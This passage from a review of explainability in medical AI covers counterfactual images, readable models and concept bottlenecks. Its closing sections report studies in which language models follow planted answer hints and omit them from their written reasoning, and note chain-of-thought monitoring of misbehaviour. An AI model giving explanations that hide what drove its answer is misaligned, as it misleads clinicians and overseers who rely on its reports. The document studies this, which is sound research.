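| Same patient without treatment | 31% | 69% |

Without treatment, the patient's risk would rise to 69%, because the infection would still have a severity of 4. A what-if search on this model would instead report that the risk falls to 31%. The same problem probably explains why PREDICT, the New Zealand equations, gave a lower risk without blood pressure medication.

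Wachter and colleagues left causal models out on purpose. One of their aims was to help people check their data for mistakes. If someone typed a lactate value of 4 when the laboratory measured 2.9, it is useful to know that the error set off the alarm, whatever lactate does in the body. They also thought that accurate causal models were too hard to build and to explain to the public. But they said that what-if explanations based on causal models might eventually help medical professionals choose an intervention.

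Medical papers sometimes confuse what would change a model's prediction with what would change the patient's condition. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, says what-if explanations demonstrate the effects of alternative interventions, which a search on a purely predictive model cannot do. The wording of an explanation can also cause this confusion. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues gave neurologists explanations of why a model had diagnosed, for example, epilepsy and not fainting. The template says that if two findings had been different, "the patient would most likely have" another diagnosis, but the software had calculated which findings would change the model's prediction. Deleting a symptom from a record can change what a doctor or a model should infer about the disease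 without changing the disease itself.

### Changes that nobody can see

The same search works on the pixels of a scan, but it often returns an image that looks identical to the original. For example, a simple classifier might add up 50,176 weighted pixels (224 by 224), with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by one grey level out of 255, up or down to match the sign of its weight, would be invisible to a radiologist but would raise the total by almost 2, enough to move an estimate from 27% to 72%.

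Computer scientists already knew such changes as adversarial perturbations, which an attacker can use to fool a classifier. Wachter and colleagues point out that their method searches for what-if explanations in essentially the same way as others search for these perturbations. An explanation of this kind is true of the classifier and shows how fragile it is, but it gives a doctor nothing to look at. The altered images seem to lie slightly outside the range of real ones, so Wachter and colleagues thought that what-if explanations for images would be unreliable until researchers could describe that range better.

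### Generating a realistic image

Most researchers now use a second model that has learned what real scans look like. (A few classifiers avoid the problem by letting the user change a named clinical finding instead of pixels.)

One option is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. A generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, so the generator's images become more realistic. In *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, Murtaza (2026) uses one generator to turn a brain scan with a tumour into a healthy-looking scan, and another to produce a map of changes that should restore the original when added to the healthy version. Training penalises any difference between the restored scan and the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. This also removes the need for scans of the same patient with and without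 the tumour, which hospitals rarely have.

However, Murtaza's training objective does not involve the classifier that a doctor might want to explain, so the images show how scans with tumours differ from healthy ones in the dataset. A given classifier may use only some of those differences, or none. To explain one classifier, developers also have to reward the generator when that classifier gives the target output.

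Diffusion models offer another way to produce realistic images. They learn to remove noise, so a program can add noise to a scan and steer the result while the model removes it. *MedDiME* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) first compresses an image of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each. It then adds noise and removes it step by step. At each removal step, the gradient of a classifier pushes the image towards the target class, while penalties keep it similar to the original. Only the 20–30% of cells that most affect the classification, plus a small margin around them, can change.

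The edits reversed the classification for 96.6% of skin photographs when the task was to turn melanomas into harmless moles or the reverse. Because the grid is so small, each image took less than a fortieth of the time needed by DiME, an earlier diffusion method. On chest X-rays, Zeng and colleagues tested only the removal of pacemakers, since current diffusion models have trouble drawing realistic ones. The classifier that guides the edits was trained on compressed images, so the results may not explain a hospital's existing network, which works on ordinary pixels.

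### Building the change from the classifier

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that all these methods explain one opaque model with another. If an edited scan shows a smaller heart, the classifier may have used the size of the heart, or the generator may simply tend to draw small hearts. Their method, from September 2026, needs no generator. For a brain scan that the classifier calls healthy, it works as follows:

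1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier says has a tumour.
2. Look up the pixels that explain that classification. A program has already found them by covering parts of the scan and checking the output. In the more successful version, these pixels are enough for the classifier to report a tumour when everything else is covered, and covering them alone makes it report no tumour.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan, by default where those pixels were in the other scan. A clinician can choose a different place.
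4. Shift each pixel inside the rectangle a little towards the nearest brightness value found among the explaining pixels, and run the classifier again.
5. Continue until the classifier reports a tumour or the scan has changed too much. In the latter case, try a larger rectangle.

Kelly and colleagues tested 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, including some in which the classifier had missed the disease. Within fairly tight limits on how different an image could look, the method changed the classification of 85% of the scans and 67% of the photographs, more than a GAN or a diffusion model did. With looser limits, the GAN and the diffusion model both changed the classification of more photographs than the new method, but they often altered the image heavily.

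"Causal" here refers to the effect of pixels on the classifier's output. The method isn't meant to predict how a tumour would grow. If a patch that looks nothing like a tumour makes the classifier report one, Kelly and colleagues regard that as a fault worth finding. A weakness of their main measure of success is that it rewards small changes, so an invisible adversarial change would score extremely well. Using brightness values from real explanations within one rectangle should make the edits easier to see, but they leave it to future work to test whether clinicians find the edits useful for auditing a model.

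### What physicians found in generated images

A single pair of images explains one output, but physicians who compare hundreds of pairs can build a general account of what a classifier uses, including faults nobody suspected.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used what-if images to examine five classifiers that separate melanomas from harmless lesions that resemble them. Two of the five were public smartphone apps. The researchers trained a separate GAN for each classifier and each type of photograph, either ordinary or taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifier for skin). From each original photograph, the GAN made one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. Comparing these two versions with each other, instead of with the original, guards against mistaking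 marks that the GAN leaves on every image for features that affect the classifier's decision.

Two dermatologists first rejected images with visible defects, leaving pairs based on 100 dermoscopic and 92 ordinary photographs for every classifier. They then worked independently, without knowing which classifier was involved or which image it had called malignant. For each pair, they judged which image looked more like melanoma and described every difference they could see. They could use their own words, because a fixed list would have limited them to features someone already expected.

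All five classifiers relied most often on how dark the lesion was. Four of them rated darker lesions as more suspicious, as dermatologists do. The fifth, ModelDerm, did the same on ordinary photographs but rated darker lesions as less suspicious on dermoscopic images, a type it was never trained on. Several classifiers also used signs that dermatologists recognise, such as the number of colours in a lesion.

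Other features had doubtful medical relevance. Hair, skin texture and brown spots away from the lesion affected some of the outputs. Darker skin around the lesion made the classifiers more likely to report cancer in ordinary photographs, most noticeably for a classifier trained only on images of light skin. The dermatologists could not tell whether this reflected skin tone or lighting, because the GAN could have changed either. Both possibilities are worrying, since cameras often capture dark skin less well.

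Pinker skin around the lesion pushed some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant". To check this without a GAN, the researchers used a simple formula to shift the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's estimates of malignancy and raised those of Scanoma, one of the apps, matching the results from the generated pairs. This is good evidence for the effect of colour. For most of the other features, the researchers had no reliable way to change one alone, so the evidence for their effects comes only from the generated images.

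In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues at Google examined classifiers for eight tasks on chest X-rays and photographs of the eye. Their generator, StylEx, has many internal settings that each tend to control one visible feature. A program turned each setting up and down and kept those that most often changed the classifier's output by more than 0.15. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then discussed what each feature was and why it might help.

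Many features were familiar, such as the spokes of a cataract or an enlarged heart. Others reflected how people live or how hospitals work:

| Prediction | Feature linked to it | The panel's hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Image exposure | Sicker patients often have portable X-rays, whose exposure varies more |
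| High blood sugar | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | The ring is more common in older people, and the older patients still in the screening programme were healthier |

In the last case, the programme referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so those who remained gave a misleading picture of older people with diabetes. As with asthma and intensive care, recognising the problem required knowing where the patients went. The eyeliner example shows even more clearly why a what-if image is not medical advice, because removing make-up does not treat anaemia.

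Lang and colleagues describe these explanations as hypotheses for further research. The panel's members discussed the images together, so one persuasive member could have influenced the rest, whereas DeGrave and colleagues collected independent, blinded judgements. The panel also could not interpret some of the features. Both audits are limited because physicians will not report a feature that people cannot see or name, even if the classifier relies on it.

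### Separating the classifier from the generator

The generator can introduce misleading changes. *TACE* (2024) reports that StylEx often alters the shape of a whole organ, which a doctor could mistake for a feature the classifier uses. Kelly and colleagues found that their GAN made very similar images from very different patients, probably because it had learned one change that fooled the classifier every time.

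DeGrave and colleagues found a subtler fault in the technique they started from. Its discriminator compared each generated "malignant" image only with real images that the classifier had also labelled malignant. If many of those happened to contain a ruler, the generator would learn to draw rulers, even if they had no effect on the classifier's output. They changed the discriminator to compare the generated images with all real ones, so that adding a ruler would help the generator only if it affected that output. They also retrained some of the generators from scratch and found that the same features varied between the benign and malignant images. The separate test of colour is still important because retraining can't rule out a bias that every generator of that design shares.

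### Measuring plausibility

Researchers in 2026 use several measures of whether a what-if record or image is plausible, most of which don't involve a doctor. Zeng and colleagues use the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones using another network's activations. A lower score is better, and their method scored 24.3 on the melanoma task, compared with 33.3 for the best earlier method. No clinician assessed the images, and because the score describes the whole set, it could be good even if some of them were anatomically impossible.

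*Fair Recourse for All* (2026) judges whether a proposed record is plausible by using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress typical records and rebuild them. If the network rebuilds the record badly, the record counts as implausible. This test could reject the record of a real patient with a rare combination of findings. It could also accept a very ordinary record that the patient in question could not attain.

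*Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026) altered patient records to create extra training data, then tested whether a licensed expert and several language models could tell 50 altered records from 50 originals. They could not do so consistently. With only 100 records and one human judge, this is weak evidence that the altered records look real, and it does not show whether the changes could have happened to those patients.

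The same gap exists for images. *When expertise fails*, a study of AI-generated pictures of the skin condition vitiligo, cites a review that found no standard clinical benchmark for telling biologically valid images from ones that only look convincing. One possible check is to compare a generated image with a real one of the same patient, such as a scan taken after the disease has cleared. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Kelly and colleagues made that comparison.

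## Models built on clinical concepts or readable rules

Heat maps, SHAP scores and what-if images help explain an already trained network. Developers can instead restrict the model from the start so that people can follow its actual calculation. For patient records, the restricted model may be a sum of curves or a short list of rules. For scans, it is usually a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named clinical findings and then uses only those findings to produce its answer.

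### A sum of curves

Logistic regression gives each finding a single weight, so an extra year of age counts the same at 30 as at 80 unless someone divides age into bands. An additive model replaces the weight with a curve. The version called GA2M also includes a few surfaces, each showing the joint effect of two findings:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, fⱼ is the curve for finding j, and fᵢⱼ is the surface for findings i and j. The program fits the curves first, then ranks every pair of findings by how much of the remaining error it explains, and keeps the best few. A doctor can view each curve as a graph and each surface as a coloured grid.

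When Caruana and colleagues refitted the pneumonia data, their model had 46 curves and 10 of the 1,035 possible surfaces. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so the constant of about −2.2 corresponds to the average risk of roughly 10%. An age of 86 adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the patient's other terms cancel out, the total is about −0.85, which the sigmoid function converts to a risk of 30%.

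The same paper applied the method to a second task, predicting which of a hospital's patients would return within 30 days:

| Model | AUROC, death from pneumonia | AUROC, readmission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
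| Neural network from the 1990s | about 0.86 | not tested |

The pneumonia test set contains only about 470 deaths, so gaps of a few thousandths could easily be chance. But there is no sign that making the model readable made its predictions worse. Part of GA2M's lead over logistic regression came from the shape of its curves, because its score fell by about 0.01 when it had to use the age bands and other ranges that doctors had drawn up for the regression.

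The asthma error is easy to see in this model, because the graph for asthma has two points and the one for patients with asthma is lower. An expert can set the term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The model also gives a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too get earlier and more aggressive care. The heart rate graph revealed a quirk in the records. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, and 91% had a rate of 0, apparently because normal rates had been coded as 0.

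Caruana (2017), in the talk *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, advises against removing features such as asthma before training. Retraining without one changes the curves of any findings correlated with it, so wheezing, for example, might pick up part of the asthma effect, where nobody would think to look. Caruana also points out that the model needs repair only for decisions about whom to admit. The unedited version works well for a health insurer, which wants to know what happens to patients under the usual care.

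Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, tested this kind of editing on answers from 442,067 Americans. Their readable model, a current form of GA2M, found 89.0% of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Over five repetitions, the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points. Setting every term that involves sex to zero still left a gap of 4.3 points, because other answers are correlated with sex. Adding a separate constant for men and women reduced the gap to 1.0 points. This has the same effect as using a separate threshold for each sex, which can also be done with an opaque model. Boosted trees with separate thresholds had a gap of 1.1 points. The readable model helped show where the gap came from, but closing the gap didn't require a readable model.

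GA2M has limits as a readable model. The readmission version has 4,456 terms, more than any doctor will study, although sorting them by size for one patient gives a short list. Different graphs can also produce the same predictions, because part of the curve for one finding can move into a surface that includes that finding without changing any total. The curves also describe only correlations. Risk jumps at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was retirement, a change in treatment or noise in the data.

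### Short rules and point scores

The Pittsburgh rule sets were too long to remember. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, blames such lengths on methods that add rules one at a time without looking for the best set overall. Newer programs search for the set of rules that minimises

share of training patients misclassified + λ × number of rules

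With λ at 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search for the best rules is hard in the worst case, but shortcuts can make it practical. A related program builds point scores like those doctors add up at the bedside. It helped one of Rudin's collaborators, who had spent months manually adjusting a screening scale for adult attention deficit disorder.

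Short rules are practical in emergency medicine because a doctor can work through them in real time. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance*, a study of children with torso injuries, therefore considered only rule sets with fewer than 10 steps.

### From image to findings to diagnosis

Rules and curves need inputs that are meaningful on their own, which individual pixels are not. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used two networks to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. The first scores ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second, which is much smaller, takes only those ten scores and estimates how severe the arthritis is, on a scale from 0 to 3. The smaller network isn't readable, but a doctor can easily test it because it has only ten named inputs.

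Developers can train the two parts in three ways:

- **Independent:** the second part learns from the radiologists' own gradings of the findings.
- **Sequential:** the second part learns from the scores that the finished first part produces.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, minimising the error in the diagnosis plus λ times the error in the findings.

On 36,369 X-rays, the typical error in the severity grade was 0.441 for an ordinary network, 0.435 for the independent version and 0.418 for the other two. The sequential version matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. However, these models require someone to grade ten findings on every training image.

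The main attraction of these models is that clinicians can correct their findings. If the model reports a bone spur that is really a flaw in the image, a radiologist can change that score and the severity estimate updates. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's scores with the recorded gradings. Correcting two findings cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist worked with the model, and the simulated one could make only the mistakes already in the recorded gradings.

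Replacing the scores with the true values did not always help. It made the severity estimate slightly worse in a joint model that gave little weight to the findings (λ = 0.01), evidently because that model's scores represented something other than the findings they were named after.

### Leakage

A radiologist grades a bone spur in whole steps, but a network can give it a score of 1.37. During joint training, the decimals can come to encode any information that helps with the diagnosis, including signs unrelated to bone spurs. This is an example of leakage, in which a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named for.

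Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed this on the same knee X-rays by limiting the model to one finding at a time. Predicting severity from a radiologist's grading of a single finding gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80. Joint models with one finding had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten. One finding cannot contain that much information about severity, so most of it must have come through the decimals. Independent models, whose second part had never seen those decimals in training, had errors between 0.58 and 0.79, about the same as the radiologists' gradings.

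Leakage can occur even when the concept model and the final classifier are trained separately. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that contained no 4s or 5s. The true answer was always no, so the concepts should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. A second network given only the two scores still got 69% right, compared with 50% for guessing. This is because each score reflects how closely an image resembles a 4 or a 5, which varies by digit. The medical equivalent would be a score for "increased tremor" that predicts Parkinson's disease well even if tremor itself does not.

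Leakage also explains why a doctor's correct edit to a concept score can make the diagnosis worse. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the edit supplies only the information the concept is supposed to carry, so any other information in the score is lost.

Researchers now measure the problem with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is how much knowing A tells you about B. A score Ĉ leaks information about the diagnosis Y if

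I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true finding. A low result is not enough to trust a model. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed this kind of leakage for four designs and found the least, 0.0017, in one that predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Nothing leaks through the bottleneck because the model goes around it.

Another test is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain. The labels then carry no information about the image or the answer, so accuracy above chance suggests leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test among others and found strong leakage in a "label-free" design, which avoids labelling findings by hand.

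Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, opposes eliminating leakage because lists of concepts are almost never complete. If a diagnosis depends on a sign that nobody listed, a strict bottleneck has to lose accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing some leakage but training the model to give good answers after someone has corrected all the concepts, so that edits keep working. This trade is reasonable if the goals are accuracy and correction, but it is less attractive to a hospital that wants a bottleneck to keep out shortcuts, since a scanner's marker could leak through as easily as an unlisted sign of disease. Espinosa Zarlenga considers that concern legitimate but regards it as a problem of neural networks in general.

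### Adding concepts to a finished network

Most hospitals that want a bottleneck already have a network and no labelled findings to retrain it with. In October 2026, a team from Iowa State University and the Mayo Clinic published a way to add one afterwards. Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, used it on a group of networks that classify ovarian masses in ultrasound images:

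1. **Align.** Take the network's activations just before its last layer and learn a linear map (plus a constant) from them to the activations of BioMedCLIP, a vision-language model trained on about 15 million medical images with text. BioMedCLIP represents images and phrases in the same space, so the software can score an image for phrases such as "papillary projections". The team chose 34 concepts with the help of clinicians.
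2. **Classify.** Train a linear layer to predict the diagnosis from the 34 scores.
3. **Search.** When the prediction is wrong, rank the concepts by how strongly a small change in each would affect the score for the right diagnosis. Switch the top concept fully on or off, then try every on-off combination of the top two, then the top three, and stop when the prediction flips.
4. **Refit.** Add the altered scores, with the right diagnosis, to a new training set and retrain only the linear layer.

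The search is greedy, so it doesn't always find the fewest changes. Even if the fifth-ranked concept alone could flip the prediction, the program would first try every combination of the four ranked above it. The search is still quick, taking at most 62 trials to go as far as five concepts.

| Model | Accuracy, familiar data | AUROC, familiar data | Accuracy, harder set | AUROC, harder set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
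| Original networks | 0.890 | 0.920 | 0.730 | 0.840 |
| Concept model | 0.850 | 0.916 | 0.740 | 0.839 |
| Concept model after refitting | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.753 | 0.839 |

The drop from 0.890 to 0.850 on the familiar test set of 164 samples is about seven more errors. On the harder set of 644, the rise from 0.740 to 0.753 is about eight more correct answers. The paper doesn't report how many answers changed in total, which we would need to know to judge whether that gain could be luck. If ten answers became right and two became wrong, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, but if 20 became right and 12 became wrong, the figure would be about 22%.

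Even if the gain is real, it is weak evidence that altering the concept scores helped. The AUROC did not change, so refitting did not make the model better at ranking patients and probably only shifted the threshold between the diagnoses. There was also no comparison with a layer refitted on the same cases with unaltered scores, which might have improved as much. The paper describes the refitting cases as held out but lists only one training set and the two test sets, so it is unclear whether the model was tested on cases used to refit it. On a chest X-ray benchmark of 1,000 images, refitting raised accuracy from 57.0% to 59.0%, a difference of at most 20 images.

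Thapa and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, and it succeeds as one. A hospital could add named findings to an existing network with a small loss of accuracy, and a clinician could see which of those findings would reverse a decision. But Thapa and colleagues report no test for leakage, so a score labelled "papillary projections" may also reflect other information. Correcting concepts has also had mixed results in other work. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) says that, on medical images unlike the training data, it often takes specialist knowledge and does not consistently improve results.

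### The argument for using only readable models

Most of the research described so far assumes that opaque models will remain in use. Rudin thinks this is a mistake for decisions that can seriously harm someone, and that trying to explain opaque models perpetuates bad practice.

Rudin argues that a simpler explanation of a model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. If the explanation is wrong for one patient in ten, a doctor cannot tell whether the current patient is one of them. Even a correct explanation can leave out too much. In one of Rudin's examples, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look nearly identical.

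This objection is strong against explanations meant to summarise a whole model, but weaker against narrow experiments, such as swapping the marker on an X-ray, which do not imitate the network. However, someone has to suspect the marker before testing it, and a readable model makes that more likely.

Rudin's next premise is that readable models need not be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful measurements. Rudin reasons that a limited dataset usually allows many different models, called the Rashomon set, to perform about equally well. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin presents this as a conjecture about typical datasets. The existence of many models with similar performance also makes underspecification worrying.

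*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies that readable models cannot adequately handle many real problems. It also cites the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. That duty is hard to dispute, but the model with the best test scores may not give the best health outcomes. The pneumonia networks, for example, had the best scores in the 1990s but might still have sent people with asthma home.

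Advocates of readable models also assume that people can use them more safely. Doctors often know things that are not in the database. If they can see what a risk score already includes, they can judge how far to adjust it. They can also argue about a questionable rule, as the Pittsburgh team did. *No silver bullet*, a reply to this line of work, objects that nobody has a rigorous definition of a readable model, and argues that even such models need explaining. The second point has some support, because the smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree's answer can be hard to compute. Rudin agrees that there is no general definition and wants each field to set its own, which could let a company call almost anything readable.

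Rudin concedes that readable models take more expertise and computing time to build, but considers this a small burden compared with the harm a flawed model can do. The harder obstacle is that a company cannot easily charge for a rule that fits on a card. One proposed remedy is to ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable one exists. A milder proposal would require developers to report how well readable models perform on the same task. This seems easier to defend, because it would produce the evidence needed to apply the ban.

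### Where accuracy is lost

For tables of ordinary clinical measurements and survey answers, the evidence favours Rudin. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models, including boosted trees, a neural network and two large models pretrained for tables. On their main task, all ten had an AUROC between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The readable model scored 0.8430, the neural network 0.8432 and logistic regression 0.8405. The readable model took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the most accurate model took 19 minutes.

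The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Many published models for this survey score about 0.89, as did all ten here when given two extra answers: whether the person had ever been diagnosed with angina or coronary heart disease, and whether they had had a chest CT scan. Both often result from a heart attack, so they are little help in screening. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst models. The result may not hold for richer data, such as continuous readings from a bedside monitor, where no one has yet chosen the meaningful measurements.

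On images, the accuracy of concept models depends on how completely people can name the features that matter. Koh and colleagues built their knee arthritis bottleneck from the findings radiologists use to grade the disease, and the independent version lost no accuracy. When the same team used 112 visible features to identify bird species, the joint bottleneck was wrong 19.9% of the time and the independent one 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The ovarian ultrasound model lost four points on familiar data. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models with automatically chosen concepts also still tend to perform worse than opaque networks.

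When a diagnosis is less well defined, developers of a bottleneck therefore have to accept lower accuracy, allow some leakage or find the missing concepts. Finding them may be impossible for some signals. Networks can recognise a patient's race in an X-ray from a cue that nobody has been able to identify. A strict bottleneck would block that cue, along with any sign of disease that radiologists have not yet named.

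## Written reasons from language models and readings of their internal activity

A language model can give reasons for a diagnosis in ordinary language. For example, it may list a patient's findings, rule out two conditions and arrive at a third. Researchers call this step-by-step text a chain of thought. It is easy to follow, but a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether it describes how the model reached the diagnosis.

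### A stated reason is another output

A language model writes its reasons the same way it writes everything else, one piece of text at a time. Nothing ensures that these reasons describe how the model computed its answer. They can still affect the answer, because each piece of text becomes part of the input for the pieces that follow. If a model writes "the potassium is dangerously high" and then gives its diagnosis, it computes the diagnosis from an input that includes that sentence. Reasons written after the diagnosis cannot have affected it.

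The way a model learned to write reasons can make them less trustworthy. *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction* (2026) describes a model that reasons in writing about a patient's history before predicting diagnoses. It learned from sample reasoning by a "teacher" model, which saw the correct diagnosis while writing. The trained model doesn't see the diagnosis, but it imitates arguments written to reach a known conclusion. The paper leaves the clinical meaning of this reasoning to further study, and proposes comparing two probabilities:

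p(diagnosis | history, reasoning) and p(diagnosis | history)

If they are equal for every diagnosis, the written reasoning had no effect. If they differ for any diagnosis, the reasoning had some effect, though it may still omit a factor that had a larger one.

### Adding a cue that changes the answer

The standard test checks whether a model's written explanation omits something that influenced its answer. Researchers ask the model the same question with and without a cue that should be irrelevant, such as a note that the answer is B. If the answer switches to B when the cue is added, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The researchers count how often the explanations mention the cue in these cases.

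Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one setup, they put worked examples before the question and made option A correct in all of them. Cues like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the cue and gave other reasons for the wrong option.

Reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering, did somewhat better in a 2025 study. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two such models six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

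In a hospital, the cue might be the remark "probably a panic attack" in a referral letter. Suppose the model gives the same diagnosis and lists the patient's age, rapid breathing and normal heart tracing as its reasons. A doctor might conclude that the model assessed the evidence for a blood clot in the lungs and found it weak. The doctor could delete the remark and run the model again to see whether the diagnosis changes.

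### The test on medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tried this on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" and asked three commercial models, all from 2025, to answer and explain. When the hint was right, the models chose the hinted answer at least 99% of the time. When it was wrong, they usually followed it anyway:

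| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Switched to it from another answer | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mention the hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 72% | 65 points | almost none |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 77% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 82% | 74 points | almost none |

One might expect a model trained to follow instructions to accept such a blunt hint. Leaving the hint out of the explanation is more worrying, because a reader would have no reason to suspect that one was involved. A program counted mentions of the hint by searching for certain wordings, so it may have missed subtle mentions.

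Claude's 51% is the share of all its explanations that mentioned the hint, including those for the 20 or so questions on which Claude did not follow it. If all 20 of those mentioned the hint to reject it, only 31 of the 80 explanations for hinted answers mentioned it, or 39%. If none of the 20 did, the figure would be 64%.

One of the older cues, making B the correct option in every worked example, had almost no effect, and the models wrongly chose B on only 1–2% of questions. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more robust, or that the exam questions may be too straightforward for the pattern to affect answers. They also describe MedOmni-45°, a 2025 medical benchmark with seven kinds of hint. It scores models on accuracy, on whether they avoid being misled by hints, and on whether their written reasons disclose the hints' influence. No model combined safety with high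 performance.

### What should count as a faithful explanation

A chain of thought can mention a hint that didn't affect the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) therefore uses a stricter rule and counts a mention only if the chain of thought relies on the hint as a reason for the answer. A mention that only questions the hint or checks it independently does not count. Rates from studies with different rules are not comparable, even when the models and hints are the same.

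*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In one example, a model had to decide whether a coin could travel along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model wrote that mercury's high viscosity would stop the coin, and answered no. With a hint attributed to a professor, it wrote that mercury has very low viscosity and would carry the coin, and answered yes. The hint may have worked by changing the written steps, which then led to the answer.

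*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes a way to study how a hint affects a model's chain of thought. Researchers stop the model at different points in the chain, let it continue many times from each point, and see where the answers start to shift. The hint might cause one glaring error or slightly bias many sentences.

The mercury example offers doctors little reassurance. The written steps may well have produced the answer, but the model made opposite claims about viscosity depending on someone else's remark. Doctors also need to know whether a referral letter can change a model's reading of a blood test in the same way.

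### Removing the evidence

A second kind of test alters the evidence or the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's chains of thought short and asked it for an answer at that point. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence as after the full reasoning, the rest of the text probably contributed little.

Afolabi and colleagues asked each model to support every step with a quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which they take as a sign that many of the stated steps did not cause the answers.

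That is weaker evidence than the hint test. One sample question describes a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and neutrophils containing large vacuoles full of microbes, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome. Without the silver hair, the other signs still suggest the same diagnosis, so a doctor would not change the answer either. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time misses such combinations.

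They also report that when the quoted findings were removed, wrong answers became right at a higher rate than right answers became wrong. But the models had given few wrong answers (8 out of 100 for ChatGPT-5), so average accuracy still fell by between 1 and 5 points, as it should if the quoted findings mattered.

*Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of medical vision-language models, points out that in tests that alter a model's reasoning, the answer may change because the model relies on that reasoning or because it follows any text it receives. The study therefore controls for where the altered text appears to come from.

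*S-Chain* (2025) trains models on written reasoning steps linked to marked regions of medical images, and reports that this makes the text match the visible evidence more closely. A doctor can then compare each statement with the region it refers to, but a statement that is true of the image may still have played no part in the model's diagnosis.

### Newer models write less of it down

Despite these faults, written reasoning has been useful for supervising AI. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far better than looking only at its actions and final outputs. OpenAI also warned that this advantage might be fragile.

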